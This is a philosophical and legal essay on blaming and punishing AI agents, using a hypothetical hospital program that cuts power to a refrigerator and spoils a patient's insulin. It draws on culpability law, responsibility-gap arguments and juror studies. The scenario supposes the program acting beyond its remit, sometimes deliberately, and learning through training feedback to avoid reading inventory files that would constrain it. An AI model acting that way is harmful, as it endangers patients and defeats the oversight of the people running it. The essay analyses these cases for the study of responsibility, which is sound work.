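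Much of what Semler says about punishing artificial agents depends on there being no chance that they are conscious. She assumes that they aren't, and that only conscious beings are moral patients. She infers that nothing we do to these agents could violate their rights or make their lives worse, so we may punish them in whatever way produces the best results. That could include destroying them, reprogramming them repeatedly, or even punishing them for wrongs they didn't commit. But if we thought there was a 10 per cent chance that one of them could suffer, punishing it for something it hadn't done would be very hard to defend.

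Knowingly making a false accusation against an AI agent might be hard to defend even if we were sure that the agent felt nothing. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that sophisticated AI systems without consciousness could be appropriate objects of love, and therefore of moral concern. Semler's agents also understand moral reasons. Such an agent would know that the accusation was false and that its accusers knew this too, and it seems possible to wrong someone in that way without causing pain.

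### Whether caution carries over to blame

Many people think we should be cautious with beings that might suffer. If there is a real chance that a crab feels pain, we should avoid boiling it alive, because we lose little by being kind to it needlessly. Behdadi and Munthe recommend caution about agency as well. They would rather treat some things as moral agents when they aren't than exclude some that are.

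The implications for blame are unclear. Caution gives us a reason to protect a possible patient. On Behdadi and Munthe's view, it also gives us a reason to include a possible agent in our moral practices, such as blame. But we are usually cautious about blame in the opposite way, since we would rather let a guilty person off than condemn an innocent one. So a small chance that the program is responsible is not enough reason to condemn it, even though a small chance that it can suffer may be enough reason not to hurt it.

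The precautionary argument is more convincing if we separate what moral agents are entitled to from the burdens they have to bear. They are entitled to explain themselves before we judge them, and to be persuaded where we would simply adjust a machine. Denying the program this treatment could be a serious wrong if it is a moral agent, and offering it would waste only a little time if it isn't. But condemning or punishing it could also be a serious wrong if the program didn't deserve it. The hospital could therefore ask the program why it cut the power and explain what was wrong with doing so, without condemning or punishing it.

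Semler's thesis offers a way to describe this response by distinguishing agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for their actions. If the program were only the first kind of agent, the hospital could truthfully say that the program had acted wrongly, and not merely malfunctioned, without saying that it was to blame. It is doubtful that any present program is even the first kind of agent.

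Zhou and colleagues would object that protecting an AI system can sometimes endanger people. They imagine operators who hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system because a social media campaign has called the shutdown a violation of its rights. If the hospital's program were cutting the power to a ward full of ventilators, such a delay could kill people. But the staff can shut down the program to prevent further harm, whether or not they think it is conscious or to blame. We similarly quarantine people with dangerous infections without thinking that they did anything wrong, although we try not to make them suffer more than necessary.

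### Decisions reserved for humans

The hospital must also decide which jobs to give the program in future. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler holds that we sometimes have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one when someone has to make a moral decision, because she thinks that some decisions call for more than moral agency. She therefore rejects the principle that we never have such a reason, which she calls Indifference, even though rejecting it might look like a prejudice in favour of our own species.

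The version in her thesis compares two cases. Mel's car has broken down, and she asks a mechanic to move her up the queue so she can get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh this against other customers' claims. Mel needs someone who will consider her request properly and answer for any mistake, and Semler thinks that an unfeeling moral agent would do. Eleanor is a soldier whose commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that might kill her. An artificial commander might take account of every relevant fact, but it couldn't share the soldiers' sense of being in it together. If it sent Eleanor into a hopeless battle, we would not be satisfied with reprogramming it, because we expect a commander to feel the weight of such a decision and live with the consequences.

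Semler thinks an artificial agent's lack of feelings and moral status matters when a decision belongs to a relationship that requires equality or shared feeling, or when we would want a wrongdoer to feel remorse. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something that functions like guilt, since it can accept that it was at fault, compensate its victims and change its procedures. Semler agrees that this is possible, but she thinks that if the company has spilled oil into the ocean, we also want someone to feel bad about it.

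Her clearest example of a job for humans is jury service. Artificial jurors might be more impartial, because sympathy for the defendant couldn't bias them. But jurors should be the defendant's peers, and artificial jurors could never undergo the kind of judgment they imposed on her. Doctors are a less clear case. For a single screening, a patient may need only a competent doctor who takes her interests seriously. During a long illness, she may reasonably want a doctor who feels how serious her situation is, even if this doesn't change the treatment.

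Some human commanders presumably feel nothing about the soldiers they send to die. If feeling is what matters, Semler's argument counts against them too. That seems to be the right result, and it helps her answer the charge of prejudice, because her objection to the artificial commander doesn't depend on its species. She claims only that we have reason to prefer a human decision, not that anyone has a right to one.

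Uncertainty about consciousness weakens Semler's claims about punishment more than her argument for reserving some decisions for people. We would need to be almost certain that an agent felt nothing before we punished it for something it hadn't done. But Eleanor could reasonably object to a commander that had only a 10 per cent chance of feeling anything about her death. In the hospital, choosing when to run a refrigerator is more like the mechanic's decision. If the insulin ran short, choosing which of two patients would go without would be more like the commander's, and the hospital would have good reason to leave that choice to a person.

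## How the law and ordinary judgment assign fault for harm by AI

If the man with diabetes sues the hospital, or a prosecutor investigates his injury, a court may have to reach a verdict before anyone knows whether the program is conscious. Courts already face a similar problem with people, whose minds they can't observe directly. Legislators and judges have responded by grading fault according to the defendant's state of mind and, in some areas of law, by ignoring it. They made these rules for people and companies, so the easiest case to start with is a human technician who does what the program did.

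### The four grades of fault

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962) is a model for legislatures and has no legal force of its own. Its drafters wanted to replace terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, had no fixed meaning. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose rules on culpability it influenced. From most to least serious, the four grades are:

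- Purpose: the person's "conscious object" is to act in a certain way or cause a certain result.
- Knowledge: she is aware that her act is of a certain kind, or that it is practically certain to cause the result.
- Recklessness: she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: she is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and her failure to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

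A court applies these grades to each element of an offence separately, so a single act can involve more than one grade. Suppose the technician in version (c) is certain that the insulin will spoil and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the man will fall ill. She spoils the insulin knowingly, but she is only reckless about his illness, because 30 per cent is far from practical certainty.

| Version | Grade for the spoiled insulin | Grade for the man's injury |
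|---|---|---|
| (a) No information | None, if nothing suggested that the contents mattered | None |
| (b) Inventory not consulted | Negligence if the lapse was gross, or recklessness if she realised there might be medicine inside | Negligence or recklessness, on the same conditions |
| (c) Foresaw the spoiling | Knowledge | Recklessness if she realised that he might need it, or knowledge if she was practically certain he would be hurt |
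| (d) Aimed at the spoiling | Purpose | As in (c), unless she also aimed to hurt him |

Under the *Model Penal Code*, when a statute doesn't specify a grade of culpability, the prosecutor has to prove at least recklessness. A technician who never thought of the inventory file would therefore be innocent of many crimes, even though most people would blame her. The Code's position is closer to Zimmerman's than to that of the philosophers who blame people for failing to notice what they could and should have noticed. But to be reckless, she would only need to be aware of the risk. She wouldn't need to believe that she was doing wrong or, in general, to know that her act was illegal.

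The law makes an exception for someone who reasonably relied on a mistaken official statement of the law. Rosen could point out that his slaveholder has a similar excuse, since the slaveholder relied on what everyone around him thought. Another rule covers people who are mistaken about what they are damaging. If the technician thought she was ruining a colleague's lunch, a court could still convict her, but only of the less serious offence she thought she was committing.

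The drafters used "person" to cover corporations where relevant, so guilt isn't limited to beings with experiences, though words like "conscious object" might suggest it is. They excluded bodily movements during sleep from voluntary acts, which would help someone like Kenneth Parks. But they counted habitual movements as voluntary, so a driver who stops at red lights while thinking about dinner still acts voluntarily. The hospital's program can't be guilty under any of these rules, because it is neither a human being nor an organisation. *Law-Following AI* points out that even laws that protect animals do so by imposing duties on people.

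Some offences require no guilty state of mind. This is called absolute liability in the Code, which mostly limits it to minor violations. If a statute made it a violation to let insulin get too warm, a court could fine the hospital even in version (a). Strict liability is more common in compensation disputes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the European Union applies it to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, and that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI.

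### Deliberate ignorance

A person might deliberately avoid learning the facts so that he can't be judged to have acted knowingly. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man who gave his name only as Ray offered Jewell $100 in a Tijuana bar to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know about the marijuana, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided learning what was in it so that he could deny responsibility if someone found the drugs.

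The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." A majority of the appeal court upheld the conviction because they thought that deliberate ignorance was as culpable as positive knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things without being absolutely certain of them.

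Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three other judges. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped present. Kennedy argued that even if the child decides to carry it home without finding out what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that a truly ignorant person can't be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge, however unreasonable his ignorance. The Ninth Circuit's later model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. A jury may not convict him on this basis if he was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish."

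Most technicians who skip the inventory file are only careless. But if one thinks the refrigerator almost certainly holds medicine, and leaves the file unopened because reading it would oblige her to leave the power on, she is like Jewell. We can blame her even under the regress argument, provided she realises she ought to look.

A program could acquire a similar habit without suspecting anything. If opening inventory files during training often kept it from saving electricity, feedback might have taught it not to open them. On Kennedy's view this would not be wilful blindness, because the program never estimated the probability that there was medicine inside. A developer who suspected that the program had learned this, and cancelled a test so that she could later say she hadn't known, would be much closer to Jewell.

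### Insanity and knowing what one is doing

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and fatally wounded Edward Drummond. Medical witnesses described M'Naghten's delusions, and the jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. The verdict led to a debate in the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, which asked the judges to explain the law. In *M'Naghten's Case*, they answered that juries should presume a defendant sane unless he clearly proves that a disease of the mind kept him from knowing "the nature and quality of the act", or from knowing that it was wrong.

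These two possibilities correspond roughly to factual and moral ignorance. If psychosis convinced a technician that the refrigerator was a bomb, she would not know what she was doing when she cut the power. The judges added that if a person is sane apart from a particular delusion, juries should treat him as if the delusion were true. A man would then escape punishment for killing someone he wrongly thought was trying to kill him, but not for killing in revenge for an imagined injury to his reputation, since that would be a crime even if the injury were real.

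The test excuses moral ignorance only when a disease causes it, so Rosen's slaveholder, who is healthy, would have no defence. It also considers only what a defendant knows and not whether he could control himself, even though M'Naghten's doctors had testified that his delusion carried him beyond his own control.

The test doesn't mention feelings either. Under its wording, a man who knew that killing was wrong but felt nothing about it would have no excuse. This doesn't prove Semler right against Véliz, because the judges were thinking about human beings and had no reason to ask what a being without experiences could know. Their presumption of sanity also assumes a human defendant. It is reasonable to make defendants prove that they are exceptions because most adults can tell right from wrong, but nobody has shown that most programs can.

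### The people who design and use the program

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the claim that present AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do. They say little in defence of it, and philosophers such as Dennett and List might disagree. But they want to solve a practical problem. If a person is liable only when she has a certain intention, a company might escape liability by giving her job to a program. They think replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not reduce the care anyone owes.

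They recommend two strategies that lawyers already use. One is to ascribe an intention regardless of what the agent had in mind, so courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to apply an objective standard, usually the care that a reasonable person would take. If a human defendant would be liable for a harm only when acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use a program would have to take reasonable care that it doesn't cause that harm. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage someone else's money, the higher standard would stay.

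Ayres and Balkin think the best reason to consider a defendant's state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that someone can be guilty of making threats online only if he understood that he was putting people in fear. Otherwise, fear of breaking the law might keep people from saying things that are legal. Programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. A critic could object that developers do have liberty to protect, and might withhold a useful program out of fear. Ayres and Balkin answer that a duty of reasonable care is flexible enough to allow useful innovation.

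They apply this to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Its designers must choose training material carefully, test and update the system, and filter out harmful answers. They must also warn users, though a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. A user who publishes what the chatbot wrote must take reasonable steps to check it, because she should know that chatbots make things up.

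In the refrigerator case, the developers would have to test whether the program finds out what equipment is for before switching it off. The hospital would have to decide carefully what the program could control and who supervised it. It would then matter much less whether the program had ignored the inventory or read it and gone ahead. This is an advantage because people may be unable to tell versions (b) and (c) apart.

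Treating the versions alike also has a drawback, since a program that sets out to spoil medicine seems more alarming than one that overlooks a file. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping such distinctions by letting courts weigh several factors and treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems. Under these approaches, a court could consider what the program was aiming at and still order a human being or a company to pay.

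### The responsibility gap

Under any standard of fault, some harms are nobody's fault. Chiappetta and Mahari describe how this might happen with AI. The developers may lack the state of mind that the law requires, the users may be too far removed from the decision, and the program can't have legal duties.

Philosophers found a moral version of this problem much earlier. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does if its makers and operators could not have predicted it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

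Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He considers the designers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself. The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, so it seems unfair to blame them for a decision it made. The officer ordered its use but didn't control which people it attacked. The weapon can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for deaths in war, so it would be wrong to use these weapons.

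A gap exists only if both the machine and the people are blameless. Semler could deny that a sufficiently advanced machine would be blameless, since she thinks an agent without feelings could deserve blame. The most common replies deny that the people are blameless.

Matthias seems too quick to conclude that if nobody could predict a particular act, nobody could foresee the harm. A vaccine manufacturer can't predict which patient will have a severe reaction, but it may know that about one in a million will. Similarly, developers who know their system is unpredictable have foreseen a risk. If they let it control hospital equipment without limits, they can't excuse themselves by saying they had no idea what it would do, because their ignorance was a reason not to give it that control. Ayres and Balkin hold that whoever hosts a program has a duty to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person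 would know that it may cause harm.

The kind of responsibility determines how much the people behind the program must have known. Under strict liability, the developers need not have foreseen anything. To be negligent, they must have been able to realise that the program might cut the power to something important. To be reckless, they must have thought of this and gone ahead anyway. They will rarely have known that a particular patient would be hurt, and will almost never have wanted it.

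The reply must limit how vague the foreseen risk can be, since "something might go wrong" is true of every machine. But developers can usually identify more specific risks, and they learn from other people's accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that trains agents to exploit software can hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

The risk must also be unjustifiable. Suppose the developers tested the program thoroughly, the hospital supervised it well, and the benefit to patients justified the small remaining risk. If the insulin spoils anyway, perhaps nobody is to blame. We accept this when a well-tested drug causes a rare reaction, and we don't usually say that a wrongdoer is missing. Version (d) feels different because the program set out to spoil the insulin. Whether a wrongdoer is missing in that case depends on whether the program can do wrong, which Véliz and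 Semler disagree about.

Sparrow has a stronger answer to the reply about foreseen risk. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately kills prisoners, and the engineers were reckless to release it. We can blame them for recklessness but not for murder, though a soldier who did the same as the weapon would have committed murder. So blaming people for foreseen risks narrows the gap between how serious the act looks and how much blame anyone deserves for it, but doesn't always close it.

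Other replies place responsibility elsewhere in an organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. A hospital could similarly make one manager responsible for choosing the program, another for its access to equipment, and a technician for checking its work. This makes it harder for each person to blame someone else, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy if they all did their jobs well.

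Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend accepting responsibility in advance, which they compare to signing a blank cheque. They think the person who signs must have sufficiently high standing. Such an agreement could settle who has to resign or pay, but probably not who deserves blame. A general who signs and then takes a foolish gamble is to blame for the gamble, but she would be even if she hadn't signed.

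IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends the work of the legal theorist Neha Jain, who reviews doctrines that courts already apply to people who act through others. For instance, a man who tricks a small child into stealing a watch is guilty of theft, although the child is not. The same rule would cover a manager who used the program to spoil insulin on purpose. It doesn't help when no human intended the harm, as in Matthias's original problem.

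### Intention and guilty minds in ordinary judgment

Jurors are ordinary people, and lawyers often define standards of care by what a reasonable person would do. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore run experiments on how people judge minds and assign blame.

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked more than 2,000 people to compare pairs of characters on 18 mental capacities. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a grown man, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The answers fell mainly along two dimensions: "experience", which included hunger, fear and pain, and "agency", which included planning, self-control and morality. The robot scored moderately on agency and very low on experience. The respondents also compared how much the characters would deserve punishment for causing someone's death. These judgments correlated strongly with the characters'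 agency scores (0.82) and only weakly with their experience scores (0.22).

This pattern fits Semler's view better than Véliz's. But only one of the 13 characters was a machine, so the correlation mostly reflects how people compare adults with babies, animals and God. The experiment also measured people's views about punishment, which doesn't show whether those views are right. European courts once tried pigs for killing children, and we don't take those trials as evidence that the pigs deserved punishment.

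Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment concerns the difference between versions (c) and (d). He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will make money but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Asked whether he had harmed the environment intentionally, 82 per cent said yes. In another story, the programme would help the environment and the chairman was equally indifferent, but only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

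The chairman is in much the same position as the technician in version (c). Many people would probably say, contrary to Bratman and Anscombe, that the technician spoiled the insulin intentionally. American courts can reach a similar result in disputes about compensation, because they treat a person who is substantially certain that her act will cause harm as if she had wanted the harm.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain Knobe's result. Our ordinary idea of intentional action may be partly moral, or disapproval of the chairman may distort people's judgment of what he was doing. Either way, we should be careful about using such judgments to decide who deserves blame. If people call an act intentional partly because they already disapprove of it, that judgment gives them no independent reason to blame the agent.

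In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human being, a group or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either happened or didn't. People judged the three kinds of agent similarly reckless and blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean only figuratively that the robot "knew" about the risk, but respondents were mostly unwilling to choose this weaker description when it was offered. People also blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't, perhaps because they sensed that blaming it would excuse human beings.

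These results make it less plausible that everyone regards blaming a robot as a joke or a metaphor. They don't show that the robot had a guilty mind, because the respondents had only the story to go by, and it said that the robot knew about the risk. We stipulated the same about the hospital's program in version (c). It is harder to establish whether any real program is in such a state.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and others found in 2020 that people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes. But Franklin and others found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations they tested. Whether people judge machines more harshly than humans seems to depend on what the machine did and whether a human shared control with it.

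### Where jurors move the blame

In a real trial, jurors can't find an AI system at fault, so we don't see whether they blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. The researchers first taught them to consider whether a party lacked care, whether it contributed to the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that provided the system and the system itself.

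Of the 190 jurors who passed a check on both cases, 69 (36.3 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave 65 per cent of the fault to the system that had deleted the data, because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave that system a smaller share and thought the company should have taught it better. The first reason is one we might give for blaming a careless employee, while the second is more like a complaint about a faulty product.

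At the end of the study, the jurors also rated the AI systems they used in daily life for agency and experience. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much fault they had given the AI in the stories (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), and two-thirds of the jurors rated the systems they used at zero for both pain and pleasure. This suggests that believing an AI system can feel is not the main reason people blame it. The evidence is indirect, because the jurors weren't rating the systems in the stories.

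Next, the researchers explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three of them had originally given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved all of the AI's 15 points to the company. Another gave 12 per cent to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user, which roughly preserved the proportions among those three. The third gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell when the AI was excluded.

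In 71 of the 97 judgments (73 per cent) in which jurors had given the AI some fault, the victim or the user ended up with noticeably more blame than before. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage." The figure depends on assuming that the company should take over all of the AI's share. If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion to everyone else's, as the second juror divided it, there was leakage in only 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). Someone who thinks the user was partly to blame for what the AI did might not regard even these 26 judgments as mistaken.

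Still, it would matter to the man with diabetes, because many American courts would reduce his compensation if jurors decided that he was partly at fault, for example for not keeping a spare supply at home. Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless providers and users of AI should each be liable for all the damages the victim is entitled to. He could then collect from the company if the user couldn't pay. But this would not help him if the blame had moved to him alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

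The jurors' divisions of fault tended to fit their answers to two other questions: whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm, and whether it was able to. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, the one who met more of these conditions received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Philosophers who blame people for what they could and should have noticed would expect roughly this result. It doesn't establish that they are right, but it suggests that their theory describes how many people think.

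In the final part of the study, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect the damages. Few changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold, but one juror lowered the victim's share from 20 per cent to zero after learning that a victim with any fault would get nothing. The juror explained that, on reflection, the victim could not have foreseen what would happen. The juror may have sincerely reconsidered, or may have decided first that the victim should be paid and then judged what the victim could have known to fit that decision.
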